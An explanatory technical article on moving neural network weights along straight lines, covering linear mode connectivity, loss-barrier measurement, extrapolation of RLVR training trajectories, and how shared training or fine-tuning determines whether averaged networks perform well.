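# Moving a neural network along a straight line in weight space: when performance changes predictably, and how this is used to extend and steer trained policies

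## What a straight-line move in weight space is, and three claims about it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The adjustable numbers in that chain are called weights. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand of them and a large language model has billions. Researchers write the list of weights as θ and picture it as a point in weight space, which has one axis for every weight. Every version of a network, including half-trained and damaged ones, is a point in this space.

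A straight-line move changes all the weights at once, each at its own constant rate. The move may go from one trained network to another, continue past a trained network, or go a short way in a chosen or random direction. Some of these moves maintain or improve the network's performance, while others ruin it. The practical problem is to tell which will happen before relying on the resulting network.

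### How a network comes by its weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction to shift each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

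A language model usually goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers train it further on examples of the answers they want. *Deep Model Fusion* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning as small adjustments to a pretrained model. The model then often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The rounds after pretraining are called post-training. A heise online news article on the international *AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training.

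Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary. A policy, in the definition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a robot the state might be the angles of its joints and the action a motor command. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The return is the total reward from one run through the task. If the policy collects reward r_t at step t, the return is

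R = Σ γᵗ r_t

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chance enters into any single run, so the quantity to maximise is the average over runs. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes it as J(θ), the expected return of the policy with weights θ. Loss and expected return are thus both functions of a point in weight space, and one can plot either of them along a line. Much of the recent work on such lines concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, and hands out the reward.

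### The line

Take two sets of weights for the same architecture, θ_A and θ_B. The straight line through them is

θ(α) = θ_A + α(θ_B − θ_A)

The step coefficient α sets how far to move along the line. At α = 0 the formula returns network A, and at α = 1 it returns network B. Values between 0 and 1 are interpolation, and α = 0.5 gives the plain average of the two networks' weights. Values above 1 are extrapolation past B, away from A. If there is only one network, with weights θ, and a direction d (one number per weight), the line is θ + αd.

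Averaging two networks' weights gives a single new network at a point on the line between them. It takes no more compute to run than either original, whereas an ensemble runs both networks and pools their outputs. No one has trained the new network, so only a test or a sound prediction can show whether it works.

People want such predictions mainly because training takes so much compute. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, note that RLVR often takes days of GPU time even for models of moderate size. A reliable forecast of the later weights from the early ones would replace much of that training with arithmetic. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports training up to 2.5 times faster this way, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report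 a 6.1-fold speedup for their most aggressive schedule. If the early part of a run fixes its direction, developers can also see where the training leads before it finishes. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) uses the line between an old model and a newly trained one for a different purpose, to balance keeping old tasks against learning new ones. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, studies how to combine sets of trained models directly in weight space, with little or no further training.

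### A network with two weights

The smallest model that shows the difficulties has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose the right answer is always x, so that ab should equal 1, and let the loss be the squared error (ab − 1)². Many pairs give zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of this form to show how linear interpolation can fail. On the line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), the weights are a = 2 − 1.5α and b = 0.5 + 1.5α, where α goes from 0 to 1, and their product is 1 + 2.25α(1 − α).

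| α | a | b | product ab | squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.625 | 0.875 | 1.422 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 0.316 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.625 | 1.422 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 2.375 | 0.297 | 0.494 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −0.688 | 2.848 |

The error is zero at both end networks and positive everywhere between them, with its peak at the midpoint. It rises quickly past the second network, and by α = 1.5 the output has the wrong sign.

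The cause is geometric. The perfect pairs form a curve, ab = 1, and a straight line between two points of a curve cuts across the bend. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function as it was, so two perfect networks can lie as far apart as one likes. Between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) the squared error at the midpoint is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error between two perfect solutions has no upper limit in much larger networks too, provided that the last two layers allow this kind of rescaling. For pairs of solutions that differ only by such a rescaling, a limit on the size of the weights also puts a limit on the error. (Reordering the hidden units of a network leaves its function unchanged as well, and that creates a separate obstacle.)

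They also calculate how far the line can be from the curve of solutions. If the curve never bends more sharply than a circle of radius 1/κ, and the two networks are a distance D apart, then every point on the line between them is within about κD²/8 of some solution, as long as κD is small. Halving the distance between the networks therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. For the two networks in the table, κD is too large for this short formula. The full formula gives a bound of 0.48, and the midpoint is 0.35 from the nearest solution.

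### Slope and curvature

If we now start from (1, 1) and add α to both weights, the product becomes (1 + α)² = 1 + 2α + α². Its slope at α = 0 is 2, so a forecast from the slope alone is 1 + 2α. At α = 0.1 the forecast is 1.20 and the true value is 1.21; at α = 1 they are 3 and 4.

The general tool behind this is the second-order Taylor expansion. For any smooth quantity F that depends on the weights, whether an output, a loss or an expected return,

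F(θ + αd) ≈ F(θ) + α(∇F · d) + ½α²(dᵀHd)

The new value is roughly the old value, plus the step times the slope in the chosen direction, plus half the squared step times the curvature in that direction. The gradient ∇F lists how fast F changes with each weight on its own. The Hessian H is a square table of how fast each of those slopes changes as each weight moves. A first-order prediction leaves out the curvature term. In the example, the gradient of ab at (1, 1) is (1, 1) and the direction d is also (1, 1), so the slope is 1 + 1 = 2. The curvature is also 2, and half of it times the squared step gives the α² term in the product. The expansion is exact here because the product of two weights has no terms above second order, whereas a deep network generally has many.

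The neglected α² is 5% of the linear term 2α at α = 0.1 and 50% at α = 1. The direction of the step matters as well as its length. Moving from (1, 1) along (1, −1), which raises one weight and lowers the other, gives the product 1 − α². The slope at α = 0 is zero, and at α = 0.1 the output has fallen only to 0.99.

The accuracy of a first-order prediction also depends on which quantity is predicted. At the weights (1, 1), the loss is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is zero in every direction and the first-order prediction is that it stays at zero. Moving in the direction (1, 1) raises the loss to 0.044 at α = 0.1, although the first-order prediction of the output is within 0.01 of the true value for the same step.

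### Three different uses of "linear"

Researchers use the word "linear" for three largely unrelated findings. One of them, linear mode connectivity, is a claim about performance. A mode is a low point of the loss that training has found, and two modes are linearly connected when the loss or error on the straight line between them barely rises above what the values at the two ends would suggest. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the error stay flat or fall along the line, and defines the largest rise as the error barrier. The two perfect pairs in the table fail this test under squared error.

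Local linearity is the claim that, for a small enough move, an output or a score changes nearly in proportion to α. It holds where the slope term outweighs the curvature term and all higher-order terms.

Trajectory linearity is the claim that weights change nearly in proportion to the number of training steps. Wang and colleagues tested this on RLVR by fitting a straight line to the history of each weight and computing R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. Over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, while in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model the values centred on about 0.4. The typical value for RLVR stayed above 0.7 across 13 combinations of model, data and algorithm. That is a strong regularity, though an R² of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. Wei and colleagues describe the path of the raw weights as curved. In their runs, the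 nearly straight part is a single dominant component of the change in each weight matrix, and its size grows almost linearly with training time (R² above 0.98 for most matrices).

A network can perform well all along a line even if its output does not change in proportion to the distance moved. Suppose the two-weight network only has to get the sign of x right. On the line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), both weights stay positive, so it never makes a mistake and the error barrier is zero. But its output rises from x to 1.5625 times x, then falls back to x. Extrapolating from the starting slope of 2.25 would give a multiplier of 3.25 at the far end, where it is actually 1. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term layerwise linear feature connectivity for the stronger property that the internal outputs of every layer are also linearly connected. In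 the paper's experiments, pairs of networks with linear mode connectivity also had this stronger property in nearly all layers, so the two seem to go together in practice even though their definitions don't require it.

Performance can get worse even when the output changes in proportion to α. From (1, 1) along (1, 1), the output follows its slope closely for small α, and all of that change takes it away from the right answer. Proportionality does limit the loss in one case. If the outputs change in exact proportion to α over the whole segment, and the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the outputs, as squared error is, then no point on the segment has a higher loss than the worse of its two ends. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) credits Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, with a related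 result that the loss falls steadily from the initial weights to the trained ones when the outputs trace a nearly straight curve in between. But local linearity covers only a neighbourhood of one network, and a second trained network may lie well outside it.

Nor does a straight path through training make the outputs change in a straight line. Wang and colleagues show why with a single layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If both grow steadily with the training step t, by Δx and ΔW per step, the output is

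(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW x₀ + W₀Δx) + t²ΔWΔx

The last term is the same kind of α² term that appeared in the two-weight network. It was very small when measured in a representative layer of a language model, and the output changed almost linearly. This result comes from particular training runs, and a run with larger changes in both factors could give a different one.

A steady path doesn't guarantee that performance will hold up as the line is extended, either. Wei and colleagues fitted a line to the dominant component over the first 50 steps of an RLVR run on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights, and then extended it. The model predicted for step 400 solved 86.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model predicted for step 1,000 solved 22.7%, below the 73.9% that the original model solved before any reinforcement learning.

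The converse fails too, since the loss can fall steadily along a line that training never followed. If the two-weight network starts at (0.5, 0) and is trained in very small steps, only b moves at first, because a has no effect on the output while b is zero. Then a begins to grow too, and the path bends until it meets the curve of perfect fits near (1.06, 0.94). Yet the loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the straight line between those two points.

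Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this start-to-finish experiment on real networks in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014). Lucas and colleagues confirmed that the loss typically falls steadily along the line, even though the training dynamics are highly non-linear. On larger modern networks, however, *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found that the loss stays high until close to the trained end, and that a barrier appears if the line starts from a checkpoint shortly after initialisation instead of from the initial weights.

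## How to measure performance along a line

To measure performance along a line, one builds a network at each of several values of α, tests each network and plots the scores. The arithmetic is easy, but small choices in the procedure can produce a false barrier or hide a real one.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the line's two endpoints. These may be the initial and final weights of one training run, the weights of two separately trained networks, or a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For separately trained networks, the line also depends on whether the hidden units of one were first reordered to match the other's (permutation alignment), because reordering moves that network to another point in weight space.

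The next step is to choose the values of α at which to measure performance. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) uses 11 values, in steps of 0.1. Frankle and colleagues use 30, and Lucas and colleagues use 50. Extrapolation also requires values above 1.

At each α, we compute every weight from the formula for the line and load the weights into the network. We can also move only part of the network. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its trained weights and kept the rest at their trained values. In an image classifier whose loss curve was mostly flat when all the layers moved together, the loss had a barrier for some blocks and fell steadily for others.

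Networks with batch normalisation need an extra step. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance, and the network stores running averages of these statistics for use after training. The stored averages describe the signals of an endpoint and don't fit a network halfway along the line. Lucas and colleagues therefore reset them at every α and recomputed them over one epoch, a full pass through the training data, so a curve with 50 points required 50 extra epochs. Layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, computes its statistics from each input, so it doesn't need this step.

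The evaluation then uses the same examples at every α, with any deliberate randomness in the network switched off. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow and colleagues left dropout, a training technique that disables random units, out of their highest-resolution curves because its noise became visible at that resolution. Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and training runs, since one pair of networks may be unusual. To allow for noise, they did not count a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as a barrier.

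### Reducing the curve to one number

The loss barrier is the largest excess of the loss on the line over what the endpoints would lead one to expect. Definitions differ in what they expect. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two ends:

B_mean = max L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where the maximum runs over all α from 0 to 1 and L is the error. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, a paper on aligning and merging separately trained networks, use the same formula with the loss. The alternative is to subtract a linear blend of the endpoint losses, which changes with α:

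B_blend = max {L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)]}

For the case where only one layer moves between two trained networks, *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation to the barrier at each α:

B(α) ≈ ½α(1 − α) dᵀ[αH_A + (1 − α)H_B]d

Here d is the difference between the two networks' weights in that layer, and H_A and H_B are the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives, which describe curvature) at the two ends. The expression is zero at both ends because it measures the excess over the blend. For a given curvature, doubling the distance quadruples the barrier, as long as the networks are close enough for the neglected third-order terms to stay small.

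A cruder measure is 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line, which does not compare that accuracy with the endpoints. The invented scores below show how much these measures can disagree. Accuracies are in percent, barriers are in percentage points of error, and the last column compares only the midpoint with the mean of the endpoints.

| Line | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | B_mean | B_blend | 1 − min. accuracy | Midpoint |
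|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 80 | 77 | 74 | 77 | 80 | 6 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Steady decline | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Hump | 78 | 84 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 22 | −7 |
| Flat and poor | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

On the steadily declining line, B_mean gives a large barrier even though no point between the ends is worse than the weaker end. Ainsworth and colleagues state their definition only for endpoints with about the same loss, which this line doesn't have. The flat line has no barrier by either definition but is still useless. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns that in both situations, when the endpoints differ greatly or both perform badly, the absence of a barrier doesn't mean that the interpolated network is good.

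Ainsworth and colleagues describe the metric's handling of the hump as an important shortcoming. In one of their experiments, with fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), some points on the line had lower loss than either endpoint, yet the barrier was still positive. The maximum includes both endpoints (α = 0 and α = 1), so B_mean is always at least half the difference between their losses, which is 1 point in the table. Neither B_mean nor B_blend can be negative, so neither can be used to measure an improvement.

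Several later papers changed the measure for this reason. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) reports a midpoint barrier that can be negative, together with the accuracy at the midpoint and at the best point on the path. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures the barrier from the low points on the line when these are below the endpoints. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024), which studies lines from the image-and-text model CLIP to fine-tuned versions of it, defines a gain in accuracy separately from the barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues changed the measure for a different reason. They divide the barrier by the endpoints' mean accuracy because a 6-point drop matters more on a hard task than on an easy one. The dip in the table then scores 0.075, and the same drop from 20% would score 0.3.

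Publishing the whole curve is safest. If there is room for only a few numbers, the two endpoint scores, the worst point and the best point give users most of what they need.

### Measuring proportional change

A barrier says nothing about whether the score changes in proportion to α. One way to check is to fit a straight line through the scores s₁, s₂, … by least squares and compute

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

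where ŝᵢ is the fitted value at αᵢ and s̄ is the mean score. A value of 1 means that all the points lie on a line. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to the history of each weight over training; here it applies to a score as α changes.

The other measure is the error of the first-order prediction, s(0) + αs′(0), where s′(0) is the slope at the start of the line. Dividing this error by the true change, s(α) − s(0), gives the error as a fraction of that change.

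The two measures can give very different impressions of the same curve. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) along (1, 1) gives the output multiplier (1 + α)², which is 1, 1.5625, 2.25, 3.0625 and 4 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 3 and an R² of 0.99, so the curve looks almost perfectly linear. But extrapolating from the starting slope of 2 gives 3 at α = 1, which misses a third of the change from 1 to 4. At α = 2, even the fitted line gives 6.9, while the true value is 9. R² describes the fit only at the measured points, so a high value is weak evidence about points further out.

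R² can also be low when a forecast is accurate. If the true score is constant along the line, the measured scores differ only because of noise, and a linear fit explains little of that variation.

### Why accuracy can jump while the loss stays smooth

The usual loss for classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This loss changes gradually as the weights move. Accuracy on a single example is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the right answer has the highest probability. If there are two possible answers and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss falls only from 0.71 to 0.67, but accuracy on that example jumps from 0 to 1.

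Loss can also change without a matching change in accuracy. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by the same positive number changes its probabilities, and hence its loss, but not its predictions. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on differently skewed parts of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original but not a higher accuracy.

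Over a large test set, examples usually cross their thresholds at different values of α, so the accuracy curve looks smooth. It jumps when many cross together. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) counted such crossings after a short move from one image classifier towards another. In their widest networks, an average of 9,880 of 10,000 test images kept the same label, 111 switched to the network's original second choice, and about 9 received some other label.

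Language models add another threshold at every token. In greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable next token. If a tiny change in the weights swaps the top two candidates early in an answer, the rest of the answer may change completely, because the model continues from different text. A program that marks only the final result then records a full point gained or lost. The return of a policy can collapse abruptly for related reasons. It therefore helps to plot the loss or the probability of the correct answer next to the accuracy.

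### How many questions are enough

A test on n independent questions estimates the true accuracy p with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval therefore extends 4.4 points on either side of the measured accuracy. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes 0.25/0.005² = 10,000 questions. For the average return of a policy, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the return over n runs.

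This noise affects the barrier more than a single score, because the barrier depends on the worst point on the line. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% at all 11 points of a grid, and each point is tested on a separate set of 500 questions. The largest downward error among the 11 independent measurements averages about 1.6 standard errors, or 3.5 percentage points, so the line will typically show a barrier of about that size where none exists. That is more than the 2-point margin used by Frankle and colleagues, whose test sets had 10,000 images or more. For the same reason, choosing the point with the best measured accuracy tends to overestimate how accurate that point is.

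Testing every α on the same questions reduces the noise considerably, because most questions get the same result at both points being compared and only those that change contribute noise. If b of the n questions go from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. In the counts from Kiss and colleagues, b was about 60 and c about 40, out of 10,000, so the gain was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.1. At the networks' accuracy of about 94.5%, two separate test sets of the same size would have given a standard error of 0.32 points, which is larger than the gain.

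### Small peaks close to the endpoints

Those counts come from a study by Kiss and colleagues of a feature that most measurements would miss. They noticed that test accuracy often rises slightly just after leaving an endpoint, before it falls towards the middle of the line. They named this rise a brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak, or BUMP. At each of three network widths, they trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, formed 50 pairs, aligned the hidden units of each pair and interpolated on a grid of 25 points. They also fixed α in advance from the training data to avoid choosing the best point on the test set.

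With α fixed in this way, the gain over the nearer endpoint averaged 0.05 points for networks 4 times the standard width, 0.12 at 8 times and 0.18 at 16 times. It was negligible at the standard width and at twice that width. The gain was larger for networks that had not finished training, at 0.73 points for the widest ones after 60 of 250 epochs. Deleting 95% of the weights of the widest networks cut their average accuracy to about 75% and increased the gain to about 1.5 points.

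They then tested several explanations for the peak, but its cause is still unknown. At a fixed α, accuracy didn't improve when they moved the first network towards a random point at the same distance, or towards a version of the second network with about half of its weight differences reversed. Adding noise to the output scores didn't reproduce the peak either. The first network also doesn't seem to copy the second one's answers. Among the images that the move corrected, the new label matched the second network's first choice about 41 times on average, and that of an unrelated third network about 39 times.

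Alignment mattered in most of these tests. On CIFAR-10, unaligned ResNet pairs lost 0.04 to 0.07 points at the fixed α. But with Tiny-10, a smaller architecture, unaligned pairs gained 0.03 to 0.08 points and aligned pairs gained only 0.01 to 0.05, so the link between alignment and the peak may not be general.

The position of the peak matters more than its height when choosing a grid. In the widest ResNets the fixed α was 0.1, the first nonzero point on an evenly spaced 11-point grid. For Tiny-10 it was between 0.003 and 0.015, which is below the first nonzero point, 0.042, of even a 25-point grid. A coarse grid is adequate for a broad barrier in the middle of the line. To look for improvements near a trained network, one should add points such as 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, choose α on separate data, and use a test set large enough to resolve tenths of a point. Separate data is needed because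 picking the best α on the test set gave an average "gain" of about 0.03 points even along random directions.

### From initial weights to trained weights

Goodfellow and colleagues usually found that the loss fell steadily along the line from initial to trained weights, a pattern now called monotonic linear interpolation. They measured seven models. To check whether their grid was too coarse, they evaluated one network at 200 points across the whole line, another 200 between α = 0 and 0.01, and 200 more between 0.99 and 1, and found no small obstacles. They also reproduced the main features of their curves with the two-weight network a·b·x.

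Exceptions appeared from the start. The line for a convolutional network (a type built for images) had a low barrier near the initial weights, and the line for a generative model crossed a second local minimum, where loss was high, that training had bypassed. Goodfellow and colleagues still concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize", but added that they had looked only at networks that performed well.

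Lucas and colleagues studied when the pattern fails. They measured each failure by the largest rise in loss from one point on the line to any later point. Large learning rates (the size of each training step), batch normalisation, and optimisers such as Adam that adapt the step for each weight all made failures common. On two sets of small greyscale images, no network trained with plain SGD at learning rates up to 0.03 showed a failure, but 71% showed one at a learning rate of 1.0. With Adam and batch normalisation, all 24 networks showed one at a learning rate of 0.03. All the networks in these counts had reached a low training loss, so a rise in loss along the line had not prevented successful training.

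Their result about nearly straight output curves can be stated exactly for squared error. If the outputs reach their targets at α = 1 and the curve they follow turns through a total of less than 90°, the loss must fall throughout. The loss can rise only if the curve heads more than 90° away from the direction of the target, and the curve would then have to turn at least that far to reach it. In the experiments, networks whose weights had moved further during training tended to have more sharply bending output curves and more failures. Lucas and colleagues therefore suggested that large distances in weight space encourage barriers.

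Vlaar and Frankle tested both that idea and the older one about easy optimisation, mainly on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Neither held up as a general rule. The loss fell steadily along the line at fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, although the highest rate should move the weights furthest. The network trained at 0.01 also had the best test accuracy of the three. Training on less data made the loss curve monotonic but the network worse. Barriers disappeared when the learning rate was lowered only for the blocks that had them, but accuracy fell substantially. Pre-training on a larger set of images did remove barriers and raise accuracy, as the original intuition predicts.

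In the larger modern networks whose loss stays high until close to the trained end, the error also stays at the level of guessing. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* traces this plateau to the last layer's biases, which are constants added to each class's score. If the initial weights are small, the part of the output that depends on the input passes through r layers, each scaled by about α, so it grows as αʳ, while the last-layer bias is scaled by α only once.

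In a trained ten-layer network, the input might favour the correct class by 20 while the biases favour another class by 0.1. At α = 0.5, the input contributes 20 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.02 and the biases 0.05, so the network picks the wrong class. The two contributions are equal at about α = 0.56, and above that the network picks the correct class. Since the biases are the same for every image, the network puts all images in one class along much of the line, then starts to classify them correctly over a short range of α. In experiments, training without biases shortened or removed the plateau in the error. Scaling the biases by a higher power of α, so that they grew at the same rate as the rest of the output, also shortened it considerably without changing the trained network.

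## Which pairs of trained networks a straight line can join

Averaging the weights of two trained networks can produce a network that does no better than guessing, even when both have the same architecture and were trained on the same data to nearly the same accuracy. Other pairs can be averaged without any loss of accuracy. The result depends mainly on how much training the two networks share. If they share none, reordering the hidden units of one network sometimes prevents the drop in accuracy.

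### Copies of one partly trained network

Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share before the error barrier between them vanishes. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained each copy to the end on the same data, but with the examples in a different order and with different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error barrier on the line between the two finished networks, and repeated the experiment with other values of k.

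| Network | Images | Barrier in test error vanishes at | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the initial weights | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large set of photographs) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

At k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights. LeNet's error still rose by less than a percentage point along the line, but the error of the four larger networks rose to the level of random guessing in the middle. A fairly short period of shared training removed this barrier for all four. On ImageNet, removing the barrier in training error took a larger k for ResNet-50, and Inception-v3 still had one at every k tested.

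A larger k also gives the copies fewer steps to drift apart, which could explain the result on its own. To check this, the researchers trained the copies for the full number of steps after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment. The barriers therefore depend on the state of the network at the split, and the length of the separate training had no visible effect on them.

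The same test predicted whether a heavily pruned network would train well. Frankle and colleagues deleted most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The pruned network matched the full network's accuracy only if two of these training runs, with different data orders, had no barrier between them. A pruned ResNet-20 ended 3.2 points below the full network with standard settings, but matched it with a lower learning rate.

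### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Two fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model share all of their pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. For comparison, they trained networks on each task from random weights. They found no barrier between fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had started from the same random weights.

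The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, two of them were 178 apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. If the networks are close enough for the approximation from the previous section to hold, a barrier grows with the square of the distance, so 4.6 times the distance would make it about 21 times as high. Distance can't fully explain the barriers, though, because on the X-rays the fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and those trained from scratch were 255 apart. By the same rule, that difference would make a barrier only about 60% higher, yet again only the networks trained from scratch had a visible one.

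The networks' internal signals differed much more than these distances suggest. Neyshabur and colleagues compared these signals in the X-ray networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. In an early group of layers, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 and two networks trained from scratch scored 0.009. Fine-tuned networks also made more of their mistakes on the same images than networks trained from scratch did. Fine-tuning seems to keep most of the pretrained network's features, so averaging two fine-tuned networks combines features that already match.

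### Barriers between different ways of solving a task

Text classifiers provide an exception. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuned versions of BERT, a pretrained language model then the usual starting point for such classifiers. All the versions for a given task had the same pretrained weights and training data, and differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the last layer, which assigns the labels.

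In one of the tasks, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A network can do well on ordinary examples by answering yes whenever the sentences use the same words. That shortcut fails on "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer". A test set called HANS consists of examples on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of networks drawn from the five best and five worst scorers on the word-overlap part of HANS. Networks in the same group were well connected. Lines between the two groups usually had a large barrier in the loss on ordinary test examples, where the shortcut does little harm.

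To sort a larger collection of networks into groups, the researchers used a stricter measure than the barrier of the whole line. Their convexity gap is the largest barrier on any segment of the line, measured against that segment's own endpoints. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0. No point has a higher loss than the ends, so the whole line has no barrier. But between the two points at 0.2 the loss rises to 0.6, which gives a convexity gap of 0.4. The two networks therefore lie on the slopes of separate low regions.

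The networks formed two clusters when grouped by this gap, and a network's cluster predicted its score on the word-overlap examples. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure but also used a shortcut, tending to accept any hypothesis that was a complete phrase from the first sentence. The researchers found similar clusters in a task that involved judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

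Sharpness is unlikely to explain the barriers in place of strategy, because the sharpness of the low-loss region around each network predicted its HANS score much less well than its cluster did. A different order of hidden units is also an unlikely cause. When Juneja and colleagues ran a method that matches the units of two networks, it left them all in place. Accuracy on ordinary examples is harder to rule out. It was similar across the networks, but its distribution differed significantly between the clusters, so the clusters may partly reflect how well the networks learned the task itself.

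Longer training didn't generally bring the clusters together. Networks near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalised better, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. One could therefore use barriers early in fine-tuning as a warning that some runs are learning a shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues attribute a more general claim to Lubana and colleagues (2023), that the absence of a linear connection between two networks indicates that they rely on different attributes of the input. This can only be true if the hidden units of the two networks are in matching order, because reordering a network's hidden units can create a barrier between the original and the copy even though both rely on the same attributes.

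### Different training objectives from one language model

Developers can train a small model on a larger model's solutions with any of several loss functions, and may then want to average the results. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared six of them on one base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights. All six runs drew on the same set of solutions to mathematics problems:

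- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains on all the solutions.
- RFT trains on the correct ones only.
- RIFT weights each solution according to its reward.
- DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives that token.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem.
- DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected solution.

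Each method's task vector is its fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For SFT, RFT and RIFT, the three pairwise cosines were between 0.967 and 0.977. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 end about a quarter of that length apart, so the lines between these models are short. Offline GRPO's task vector had a cosine of about 0.74 with this group, and DFT's had a cosine of 0.57 with SFT's. DPO's was almost at right angles to those of SFT, RFT and RIFT, with cosines of about 0.06.

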